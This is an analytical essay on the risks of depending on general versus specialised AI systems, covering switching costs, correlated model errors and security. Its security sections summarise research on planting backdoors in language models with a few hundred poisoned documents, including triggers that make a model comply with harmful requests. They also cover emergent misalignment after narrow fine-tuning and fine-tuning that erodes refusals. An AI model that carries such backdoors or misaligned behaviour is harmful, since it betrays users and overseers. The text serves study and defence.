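What a user loses depends mainly on the gap in value between the lost system and the best substitute available, and on how quickly the user can start using that substitute. Let v be what the lost system is worth to the user per day, f what the substitute is worth per day, d the number of days without the original, g the number of days before the substitute is working, and m the one-off cost of moving. Then

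loss = g · v + (d − g) · (v − f) + m

Suppose Fable 5 was worth $1,000 a day to a firm, Opus 4.8 was worth $950, and moving between them cost $2,000. If the move took one day, the 19-day suspension would have cost the firm $3,900: $1,000 for the day without a model, $900 for the 18 days on Opus 4.8, and $2,000 for the move. With no substitute, it would have lost $19,000. If the firm had to spend ten days checking Opus 4.8 before using it, it would have lost $12,450, even though Opus 4.8 was still worth $950 a day.

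A weaker substitute can therefore be better if it is ready to use. If the firm had already approved and connected a model worth only $900 a day, it could have switched immediately and lost $1,900.

| Case | Notice | Time without the system | Who was affected | Main fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, government order, 2026 | Under 5 hours | About 19 days | All customers worldwide | Opus 4.8 |
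| Cursor, change of owner, 2026 | 76 days | None for existing models | Users of OpenAI models in Cursor | Own account, or other models in Cursor |
| Windsurf, expected takeover, 2025 | Under 5 days | About six weeks | Users of Claude in Windsurf | Own account, or other models in Windsurf |
| GPT-5 in the API, retirement, 2026 | 6 months | Permanent | Software built on GPT-5 | Newer OpenAI models |
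| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, retirement, 2025 | None | Days | ChatGPT users | GPT-5 |
| OpenAI outage, technical fault, 2025 | None | Much of a day | Many users of ChatGPT and the API | Another supplier |

Two users can lose very different amounts from the same withdrawal of access. For the developers in Hua's study, v and f were close and g was less than a day. A bank that has to validate every model before use might have the same v and f but a g of several weeks. For a user who asks about dangerous chemicals for a legitimate safety job, f may be low because every American supplier blocks similar questions.

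For a permanent withdrawal, d has no end, so even a small daily gap adds up. But v − f can be negative if the new model is better or cheaper, and the firm then recovers its moving costs over time. In the example above, a company that finds GPT-6 Luna good enough to replace GPT-5 mini saves $30 a month. If testing costs $600, the company breaks even after 20 months, by which time OpenAI may well have retired Luna too.

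None of these cases compares a specialised tool with a general system that does the same work, so they can't test El-Mhamdi and colleagues' claim that specialised tools are safer for users. Hua compared one general model with another. A firm that uses a general system for six tasks has to move all six at once if that system fails, probably with the same few engineers, while losing one narrow tool stops only one task. However, several companies sell general models of similar quality, while a narrow tool may have no close rival. For the firm with six tasks, g could be longer but v − f smaller.

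Providers withdraw specialised systems too. OpenAI plans to retire whisper-1, which only turns speech into text, from its API on 26 February 2027. But OpenAI began publishing the weights of its Whisper models in 2022, so users with a suitable computer can keep transcribing with one of them after the hosted version stops. GPT-5 users don't have that option because OpenAI never released that model's weights.

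## Whether specialised tools reduce dependence

A hospital that replaces one chatbot with six specialised tools may still depend on a single AI developer, because all six vendors may rent the same model. Each tool also needs a computer to run on, usually someone else's data, and a vendor that stays in business. The hospital is less dependent if the tools share few of these things and it could replace each one quickly.

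### What a specialised tool relies on

Buyers can't easily check which base model a specialised tool uses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Two of them, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. Two products with the same base model would give a similar result, but the figure doesn't prove a link. A firm that bought one of these models as a backup for the other would gain very little.

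If a specialist fine-tunes a closed model, the result runs only on the developer's servers. OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning, and existing customers can train new versions only until 6 January 2027, according to *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on its community forum. Tuned versions stop working when their base models are retired, and OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.1 and several others on 1 April 2027. A firm whose tool was tuned from one of these models will lose it almost three months after losing the ability to train a replacement on the same platform.

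The developer of a general-purpose model may also object to a company that builds specialised tools on it. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems with its models, according to *Access Revoked*, a newsletter article about the Cursor dispute. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after finding that OpenAI employees had used it for internal tests before a major launch. A company that sells legal or financial software could come closer to breaking such terms if it starts training its own models.

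Developers who build a whole specialised model themselves still need computing power. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, does one job and needs no language model. But Cognizant's *The UK's AI Sovereignty Problem Goes Deeper Than Which Model You Buy* (2026) reports "material cost and latency penalties" when the consultancy tried to run it outside Google's systems. Cognizant, which sells advice on such problems, gives no figures. Governments can also restrict access to rented chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using AI chips remotely, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. A model small enough to run on an ordinary computer avoids most of these risks.

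A specialised tool can lose the data it needs even when its model still works. ECMWF's AIFS needs someone to supply current atmospheric data for each forecast. A legal research tool would still answer questions if a publisher ended its licence to use the publisher's cases, but without those cases it might be of little use to a lawyer.

| How the specialised tool was made | If a frontier developer withdraws its models | What the tool still needs |
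|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch, such as AIFS | Keeps working | A computer and current data |
| Fine-tuned from an open-weight model, such as TranslateGemma | A downloaded copy keeps working | A computer, and a newer base model for major upgrades |
| Distilled from a closed model, with the user holding the weights | Keeps working | A computer, and a teacher model for retraining |
| Fine-tuned from a closed model on the developer's servers | Stops | The developer |
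| Narrow interface to a rented general model | Stops until the vendor connects another model | The vendor and its supplier |

In the table, only the tools whose weights the user holds keep working. A downloaded general-purpose model would keep working for the same reason, so the table supports having a copy of the model but gives little evidence about how many tasks the model should do.

### Copies that nobody can recall

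Some American companies have used open-weight models from China to build specialised tools, a practice the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigated with the House's committee on China. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Each day, one helps with about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. No Chinese supplier can therefore end their access by cancelling a contract.

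But a firm can depend on a model without depending on its supplier. DoorDash estimated that it would take six months to replace one Chinese model that it had built into a larger system. The model's developer can't recall it, but the US government could forbid its use. An order made public in October 2026 bans DeepSeek's models from the systems of federal civilian agencies, and the committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. That gave Cursor an alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic, but Mint reports that the company now plans to "explore phasing out" such models because of geopolitical risk.

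The committees argue that China releases open-weight models deliberately to make other countries dependent, and that its developers have begun to earn revenue from that dependence. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds their report vague about specific security risks, which he thinks apply to AI systems from any country. He takes the possibility of long-term dependence more seriously. A firm can keep running the copy it has, but no developer has to publish the next version, and an old model may fall behind those that competitors use.

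### Ten workflows and a 20-day loss

Suppose a firm uses AI for ten workflows, or routine pieces of work, such as answering customer emails and checking invoices. Losing a system stops the workflows that rely on it for 20 days. If one general system runs all ten, and the chance of losing it in a given year is 2%, the average loss is

0.02 × 10 workflows × 20 days = 4 workflow-days a year

With ten specialised tools that each carry the same 2% risk and fail independently, the firm also loses 4 workflow-days a year on average. The chance of losing all ten in the same year falls to about 1 in 10¹⁷, but the chance of losing at least one rises to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, so interruptions are smaller but more frequent.

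Small vendors may also be more likely to fail or change hands. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, the average loss is 10 workflow-days. If all ten vendors rent the same base model, each tool stops when either its vendor or the base model does. The chance of that is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%, so the average loss rises to 13.8 workflow-days, and there is again a 2% chance that all ten tools stop at once. These percentages are illustrative.

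| Arrangement | Average workflow-days lost per year | Chance of losing all ten | Chance of losing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general system, 2% risk | 4 | 2% | 2% |
| Ten independent tools, 2% risk each | 4 | Almost none | 18% |
| Ten independent tools, 5% risk each | 10 | Almost none | 40% |
| Ten vendors at 5%, one shared base model at 2% | 13.8 | 2% | 41% |

Ten interrupted workflows may be more than ten times as bad as one, because staff can often cover a small interruption by hand. The averages don't account for this. If the firm's staff could keep any two workflows going, losing the general system would stop eight, for an average loss of 3.2 workflow-days a year. Ten independent tools, each with a 5% chance of failing in a given year, would lose at most about 0.25 workflow-days on average, even if all the failures in a year happened at the same time. In this case the firm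 is better off with ten vendors that are each less reliable than the general supplier.

Narrow tools do much worse when every piece of work has to pass through all ten, because losing any one stops everything. With a 2% risk for each tool, the average loss is about 40 workflow-days a year, ten times the loss with the general system. A firm that splits one job among several narrow tools adds points of failure unless it can replace or skip each one.

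El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose reducing dependence in chains of modules by having different makers offer interchangeable versions of each module. Their example is the AT Protocol, an open standard for social media that separates data storage, message collection, labelling, feeds and apps, so that different organisations can run each part. If the company behind one feed closes, its users can choose another and keep the rest. This protection depends on someone else offering the same module, so a narrow tool with a single maker can't provide it.

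### When tools make the same mistakes

Several tools can also fail together, even while all their suppliers are running normally, if they give the same wrong answer. Researchers call reliance on one algorithm across a whole field "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with planting a single crop that one disease could destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this reliance can make decisions worse even without an unexpected shock.

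In one model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own hiring manager or an algorithm that both firms can use. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available. Suppose the three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. A manager ranks them correctly half the time and otherwise at random, while the algorithm ranks them correctly 53% of the time and otherwise at random. Each firm does better with the algorithm, whichever method the other uses. But when both use it, the combined value of their two hires averages 12.65, compared with 12.71 when both use their own managers.

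The loss arises because any mistake in the shared ranking also affects the firm that hires second, while a separate manager would assess the candidates independently. In this example the loss is only about half a percent, and it disappears once the algorithm is right more than about 54% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that the paradox can occur for a broad class of rankings, but a shared algorithm that is much better than the alternatives is still worth using.

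Other theoretical work is also less alarming. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much value a similar hiring market can lose and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people miss out whether or not firms share an algorithm, because a candidate whom the first firm ranks second may be the best one left for the next firm.

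They accept that several different algorithms of equal quality provide more information than one. But a single system that combines them could do at least as well, if anyone can build it. It would deal with the shared mistakes, but every user would depend on whoever ran it.

Language models share mistakes, and switching to another company's model removes few of them. When two models in the test by Kim and colleagues were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often than other pairs. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

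Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. But all 20 firms were filling the same job, so some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuitable, and the comparison with random ranking overstates how many people the models' shared errors excluded.

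More recent studies mostly agree. They often report an error correlation, which is 0 when one model's mistakes are unrelated to another's and 1 when the two rise and fall together exactly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

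Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert the correlation into a number of independent opinions. For n models with an average error correlation of ρ, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

When choosing the better of two answers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 made errors with a correlation of 0.56, so the agreement of all three was worth about 1.4 independent opinions. On numerical estimation, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of small models. By the same calculation, 30 such models are worth about 1.65 independent ones. A hospital that checks one AI tool's advice against two others may be getting much less reassurance than it thinks.

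Using a different kind of model can make the errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. Between a frontier model and a small open-weight model, it was only 0.07. But the small models were much less accurate, and a vote that included them scored 91.5%, slightly below the 93.3% from a vote among only GPT, Claude and Grok. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also reports an exception among the leading models. Claude and Gemini had nearly unrelated errors on its 62 tasks, with a correlation of 0.12, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. A buyer therefore has to measure shared errors on its own work, because it can't infer them from the brand names or from how narrow the task is.

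A specialised tool is most likely to make different mistakes from a general-purpose model if it learned from different data. A model trained on weather measurements shouldn't share a language model's errors about Colombian law, but six narrow interfaces to that language model probably would.

### Second suppliers, routers and fallbacks

A firm can also keep its general system and prepare a replacement. In the ten-workflow example, suppose the firm has approved a second general supplier of equal quality and can move everything to it in one day. If the first supplier fails, the firm then loses 10 workflow-days instead of 200, and the yearly average falls from 4 to 0.2. This leaves out the small chance that both suppliers fail independently at the same time. With ten specialised tools at the same 2% risk, the average stays at 4, because the losses are spread differently but each lasts just as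 long.

The second supplier is much less useful if one event, such as a government order like the one that suspended Fable 5, can stop both. If half of all losses affected both suppliers, the average would rise to 2.1 workflow-days. If the backup were instead a downloaded open-weight model that took a day to start and did 80% as much useful work, the average would be about 0.96 workflow-days. With these numbers, the open-weight model is the better backup if more than a fifth of losses affect both suppliers.

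The 80% is a guess, and the gap between open and closed models varies with the task and with the size of model a firm can run. Hossain and colleagues compared three frontier models with five small open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters. On one set of questions, the frontier models were right 92% of the time on average and the small models 66%. On another set, about which answer was safer, the figures were 71% and 65%. Larger open-weight models do better. The House report says the leading Chinese ones have "near-frontier performance", and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance.

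Open-weight models are often much cheaper to use. According to Uren, the House report finds that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when users rent both as online services. The report doesn't estimate the cost of running a model on one's own machines, which depends mostly on how heavily they are used.

If a server large enough for a strong open-weight model rents for $20 an hour, or about $14,600 a month, it costs less than a closed model at $10 per million tokens once a firm uses more than about 1.5 billion tokens a month. It costs less than a hosted open-weight model at a thirtieth of that price only above about 44 billion tokens a month, if one server could handle that many. Below that volume, a firm would be paying extra for control. It could instead rent the open-weight model from one of several hosting companies and, if that company failed, move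 to another and keep the same model.

Keeping a server idle as insurance is even harder to justify. If a workflow-day is worth $1,000, the fallback saves the firm about $3,000 a year on average, while the server would cost about $175,000 a year. Keeping a tested copy of the model and renting a server for the 20 days would cost $9,600. However, after a sudden withdrawal, many other firms might want to rent servers at the same time. A firm that already runs the open-weight model for part of its daily work would have the hardware and staff ready.

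A router, software that sends each request to one of several models, can cut the time it takes to switch models from a day to minutes. It is less useful for improving answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models on a mix of questions. The best single model was right 92.3% of the time. A perfect router, which would always pick a model with the right answer if there was one, would have reached 96.7%. None of the four real routers he built came close to that figure. One of them, a language model given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the same model.

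Chen found that all 67 models he tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 harder mathematics questions, so no router could have helped with those. This estimate of shared failures is rough because it rests on only 17 questions. A router also creates a new dependence if one company operates it. A firm that relies on the router to switch away from a failed supplier needs a way to reach the models directly when the router fails.

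Common interfaces help reduce dependence by letting a firm change models without rewriting the surrounding software. In TechRadar, the head of Autonomize AI advises firms to keep business rules separate from the instructions that call a model, and to store their test questions, prompts and records of staff corrections in their own systems. He suggests that a firm is too dependent if changing models means redesigning an application instead of running a test and changing a setting. A shared interface guarantees only that the new model can receive requests, so the firm still needs its test questions to check whether the answers are good enough.

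### When narrowness helps

A narrow tool is easier to replace if the buyer can define exactly what it should do. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use the example of SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short digital fingerprint. Two correct versions always give the same fingerprint for the same file, so a firm can test a replacement quickly. But nearly all modern software uses SHA-256, so a flaw in the function itself would affect nearly everyone, whoever supplied their version.

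For tasks that are hard to specify, such as drafting emails, a narrow tool needs somewhat less testing than a general system because there are fewer tasks to check, but each check takes just as long. A narrow tool can be harder to replace if it relies on exclusive access to data, such as certain medical journals.

Specialised models are also cheaper to own, because they are smaller and need much less hardware. A hospital can therefore keep its own copy of a translation model at low cost, but renting the same model from a single vendor would leave it dependent on that vendor.

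El-Mhamdi and colleagues draw a similar distinction in discussing decentralisation, which they call a partial exception to their case. The parts of a decentralised system may all do the same tasks, as the states in a federation do, and a fault in one part needn't spread to the others. If two hospitals each run their own copy of one general model, an outage at one needn't affect the other. The hospitals would still share the model's mistakes, so either would need a different model for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

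## Security and testing of narrow and broad systems

Hospitals that run the same model share its accidental mistakes and any weakness that an attacker finds or plants in it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that general systems are harder to secure, test and contain than specialised ones. The evidence on security is mixed and has more to do with size and data than with the number of tasks. The argument about testing and containment is stronger, but many specialised AI tools don't get these benefits because they contain a general model.

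### Noise, outliers and long inputs

A model can memorise private details from its training data and later reveal them. The leading defence, differential privacy, limits how much any one record can change the model. At each training step, the developer caps the influence of every record and then adds random noise to every parameter. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that this works less well for larger models, which need noise in more places. If C is the cap, d the number of parameters in training, n the number of records in each step and z the noise level that the privacy guarantee requires, then

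typical size of the noise = z · C · √d / n

The useful part of the step can't be larger than C. With z = 1, 10,000 records per step and a million parameters, the noise is a tenth of C. With 100 million parameters, the noise is as large as C, and the developer needs ten times as many records per step to bring it back to a tenth of C.

The formula overstates the harm from noise, since noise in some directions hardly affects the answers. It also counts only the parameters being trained. If a firm freezes a large model and trains only a small add-on, a method called LoRA, only the add-on needs noise. This protects the firm's own records but not the data used to train the original model.

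A similar calculation applies to poisoning. Developers try to remove training examples that look unusual. Suppose clean examples have a standard deviation of 1 on each of d measurements. A typical clean example then lies about √d from the average, so a filter can't remove everything at that distance without discarding clean data. An attacker who controls 1% of the examples could place them all √d away in the same direction and move the average by 0.01 · √d, which is 0.1 with 100 measurements and 10 with a million. A filter that looks for many examples shifted in the same direction would catch this crude attack, but it takes more computation.

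Neither calculation depends on how many tasks the model does. A recommendation engine with trillions of parameters is specialised by El-Mhamdi and colleagues' definition, but it would be about as hard to protect as a language model of the same size.

The other two points are more directly about generality. A developer who wants a model to do many things needs varied data, usually from the web, and harmful or private material is harder to spot in a varied collection. An advertisement would stand out among temperature readings but not among web pages. A model that accepts long inputs also gives an attacker more room to steer it away from its rules. But some narrow tools need long inputs too. A contract-review tool has to read whole contracts, including any text the other side has added to mislead it.

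### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities have measured how data poisoning changes with scale (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more text, in line with the Chinchilla rule. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text to teach the models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that in this case was producing gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

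The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage in other settings too. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger switched its answers from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. In that test, raising the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

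These results support El-Mhamdi and colleagues' worry about web data, since a bigger collection gives an attacker more places to plant 250 documents and does little to dilute them. They give much less support to the claim that more parameters mean more vulnerability, because the attack worked about equally well at every size. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn a backdoor slightly more easily, which would offset any dilution by their extra clean text. They didn't test whether variety hides poison, because they didn't compare varied data with uniform data.

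A small dataset is easier to inspect for poisoned documents than a large one, though the poisoned documents are no less effective in it. A reviewer who reads a random 1% of the documents has a 92% chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned ones, whatever the size of the collection. That means reading 1,000 documents for a specialist with 100,000, and ten million for a developer with a billion. The reviewer also has to recognise the poisoned documents, which is easy if they contain gibberish and much harder if they contain slightly wrong medical advice.

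A tool made by fine-tuning a general model is exposed to attack through both the general model's data and its own. It is uncertain whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the later stages. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but Souly and colleagues didn't test the full sequence of safety training that commercial models go through. They also tested only simple behaviours in models much smaller than the leading ones.

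### When narrow training changes everything else

Fine-tuning a general model for one job can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, sometimes telling users to electrocute themselves or suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

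OpenAI researchers reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each question. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set of answers, then asked every copy 44 open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Copies trained on correct answers showed no misalignment, but those trained on wrong answers in any field became broadly misaligned, slightly more so when the answers were subtly wrong than when they were obviously wrong.

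In tests that mixed good and bad training data, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but with code it appeared only once three quarters were bad. So a firm with a few errors in its training data probably won't see the effect, though the threshold could be quite different for another model or field.

Small models can show high rates of emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, each on harmful advice in a single field. They asked each version 168 questions from outside its field, eight times per question, and had another AI model judge the answers.

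| Field of the harmful advice | Misaligned answers outside the field |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 26.8% |
| Finance | 34.5% |
| Extreme sports | 27.3% |

A version trained on good medical advice gave no misaligned answers out of 112 in a pilot, but the pilot used different questions, so the comparison is rough.

Pre-training probably explains this. A general model learns from its text how characters of many kinds talk, including villains and people who give sarcastic bad advice. Wang and colleagues found internal features that correspond to such characters, and training on wrong answers strengthened them. Artificially raising the "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers too, and lowering the feature in the fine-tuned copies suppressed them. Haseeb and Tahir identified the five attention heads (components that determine which earlier words the model draws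 on) that mattered most in each version, and three were the same in all of them. Restoring each version's five heads to their original state cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance version, on a test of only nine questions.

The effects of training matter when defining a specialised system. A chatbot that only gives car advice offers users one task, but training it for that task also changes parameters that affect its answers on other subjects. A weather model trained from scratch has not learned to imitate villainous characters, so its training cannot strengthen that behaviour.

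Later work suggests the effect is real but hard to measure. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier studies for relying on small sets of questions, sometimes fewer than ten, and on a single score that may not separate malice from a general loss of ability. They tested eight open-weight models on 13 fine-tuning datasets, using 3,202 test items that covered eight kinds of bad behaviour and leaving out items from the field of the training data. Almost every dataset had a control with the same prompts and good answers, and the controls showed almost no effect. Models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour could misbehave in very different ways. One might deceive more while another discriminates more, so a buyer who looks only at the overall score could miss the behaviour that matters to them.

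Researchers also disagree about how easily a developer can undo the damage. Wang and colleagues repaired their insecure-code model with about 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on bad and good financial advice. The model recovered after only 40 good examples and then resisted another round of bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. A firm that repairs a tool this way should therefore keep testing it.

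### Harmless data can weaken safety too

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests even when the data are harmless. Most firms fine-tune on correct data, so this is a more ordinary risk for them than emergent misalignment. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, warn that well-intentioned developers are probably unaware of the effect. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions substantially reduced its refusals. A training method designed to protect refusals preserved far more of them, with only a small loss in medical performance.

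In two studies, medical versions of general models did worse on safety tests than the originals. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tested medical safety in Japanese conversations, a medical model built on Qwen3-8B scored 4.50, against 5.60 for Qwen3-8B itself. The gap was wider for a 32-billion-parameter pair, with 4.85 for the medical model and 6.40 for the general one. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found a medical version of Qwen3-8B worse than the original on every safety measure it used, and more biased between demographic groups.

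Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning, but the UltraMedical models consistently became safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. Fraser and colleagues found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup could shift a model's safety scores, so single results should be interpreted with care.

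A hospital that buys a fine-tuned tool should therefore test it on more than the task it was bought for. It can also restrict the tool's output. If a model that sorts emails can return only one of 20 department names, any bad behaviour it has picked up can only show up as a wrong department name. A tool that writes free text has no such limit, even if it is advertised for a narrow purpose.

### Testing and containing one part at a time

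El-Mhamdi and colleagues base their engineering argument on modularity, which means building a system from separate parts that engineers can test and replace one at a time. Their model case is SHA-256, a function that computes fingerprints of data. It does one small thing, and cryptographers have been able to study it for decades.

SHA-256, which computes a short fingerprint of a file, is an unusually favourable example of a narrow system because its specification fixes the output for every possible input. Even so, nobody has proved that finding two files with the same fingerprint is infeasible. People trust SHA-256 because many experts have tried to find such a pair and failed. A model that reads scans has no formula for the right answer, and its maker will probably replace it within a few years.

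Narrow AI models still have an advantage in testing. Wang, Selbst and colleagues explain that a model trained for one task has a clear target, a limited range of inputs and results that other testers can reproduce. Developers usually test such a model on examples with known answers that they kept out of training. If an email sorter makes 80 mistakes on 2,000 such emails, its error rate is about 4%, give or take 0.9 percentage points. Testers of general models instead measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and the results can be a poor guide to how well the model will do a particular job.

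A buyer can run the same email test on a general model, so a narrow model is only slightly easier to test for a single task. The difference grows when staff can ask the general model for anything, because nobody can test every request in advance. Testing on ordinary cases doesn't measure security, because an attacker chooses the inputs. A narrow model with a backdoor would pass the email test unless one of the 2,000 emails happened to contain the trigger.

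Since tests miss such things, El-Mhamdi and colleagues also rely on least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the access its task needs. A model that answers questions shouldn't be able to reach the internet, the file system or the webcam unless its job requires it. This limits the harm a flawed or hacked model can do.

Suppose a firm has ten workflows, each with its own database, and an attacker has a 1% chance a year of getting in through any one of them. If a single assistant has access to all ten databases, the chance of a break-in is 9.6% a year and each break-in exposes every database, so an average of 0.96 databases are exposed a year. If each workflow can reach only its own database, the average is 0.1. This gain comes from dividing access, so the firm would get the same protection from one general model running in ten separate sessions with separate permissions. Narrow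 tools divide access by default, while a general assistant is more convenient when it has access to everything.

Limiting a component's access doesn't make a system secure if other parts of the system act on the component's output without checking it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention an email assistant that sends its own replies. An attacker could use it to spread spam from one mailbox to the next, even if it only has permission to read and send email.

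### Tasks that nobody can fully specify

Programmers can test a component against an exact specification, and modern programming languages also let them state some of its properties in the code for the computer to check before the program runs. Related cryptographic methods can prove that somebody carried out a computation as promised. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that developers could one day use these methods to prove that they trained a model only on legally obtained data, without revealing the data. But such a proof would not show that the model's answers are right.

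They give two reasons why tasks such as translation, email drafting and moderation are hard to specify. The first is that some tasks are too complex. A full specification of translation would be a program that decides whether any given translator is correct, and they report a conjecture that for many tasks such a program would need more than a million lines. It would have to cover how formal a letter should sound and how to handle a joke that works in only one language. The second is that people disagree about what some tasks require, such as whether a moderator should leave up a post that quotes a slur in order to condemn it, and a more detailed specification wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

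El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose specifying who decides and how, on the model of a constitution. Their software example is WeBuildAI, which helped a nonprofit choose who receives donated food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and the nonprofit itself could write their own rules or let the software learn their preferences, and the software then combined the results.

This is a reasonable way to handle disagreement, but it only solves part of the complexity problem. If the software learns a volunteer's preferences, someone has to check that it learned them correctly, again without an exact specification. The approach suits narrow systems better than broad ones, because a food charity can list the people its decisions affect, while the makers of a general chatbot would have to include almost everyone.

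### Tools that fit too tightly

A precise specification can also be wrong, and a tool built to it may then work well in one setting and fail in others, a problem El-Mhamdi and colleagues call hypertelia. The risk grows when software automatically divides work into ever finer tasks, because a person or another program still has to decide what each piece should specialise in.

The legal research tools that searched only their own databases, and so missed recent developments, are a mild example. How much this matters depends on how often unusual cases turn up. Suppose a scan reader gets 2% of cases wrong on the type of machine it learned from and 40% wrong on others, while a general model gets 5% wrong on both. The specialised reader makes fewer mistakes if fewer than about 8% of the scans come from other machines. A hospital that replaces its scanners could exceed that share within a week.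 The specialised reader would be much safer if it could recognise an unfamiliar scan and send it to a radiologist.

### The cost of joining the parts

When work is divided among many tools, the connections between them also need testing. Two tools can each pass their own tests and still fail together, for instance if one writes 3/4 for the third of April and the other reads it as the fourth of March. Ten tools that all exchange data directly have 45 connections. If each connection takes two days to test, testing them all takes 90 days of work, and replacing one tool means testing nine connections again. Sending everything through a central hub reduces the number to ten, but the hub can then read all the data, which removes some of the protection that separate access provided.

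Errors also build up when specialised tools work in sequence. If an insurer handles a claim in five steps and each tool is right 98% of the time, the whole claim is handled correctly only about 90% of the time, unless a later step catches an earlier mistake. A general model that handled the whole claim correctly 93% of the time would do better, even if it were worse than the specialised tool at every step.

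The costs are highest for the tasks that are hardest to specify. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite Grossman and Hart's 1986 finding that firms have strong reasons to bring work in-house when they can't write down exactly what a supplier must deliver. An insurer can easily buy a tool that extracts policy numbers, because both sides can check the numbers. But if it splits the drafting of settlement letters between two suppliers, it may never find out which one is responsible for a bad letter.

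## What generality gives the developer

An AI developer can avoid the insurer's problem by giving work to its own general model when it can't write down exactly what it wants from a supplier. This is the most direct way in which generality could give its owner the autonomy and resilience that El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede it offers. Here, autonomy means that the developer can keep working when outsiders refuse to help, and resilience means that it can keep working after a failure.

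### Reasons to make instead of buy

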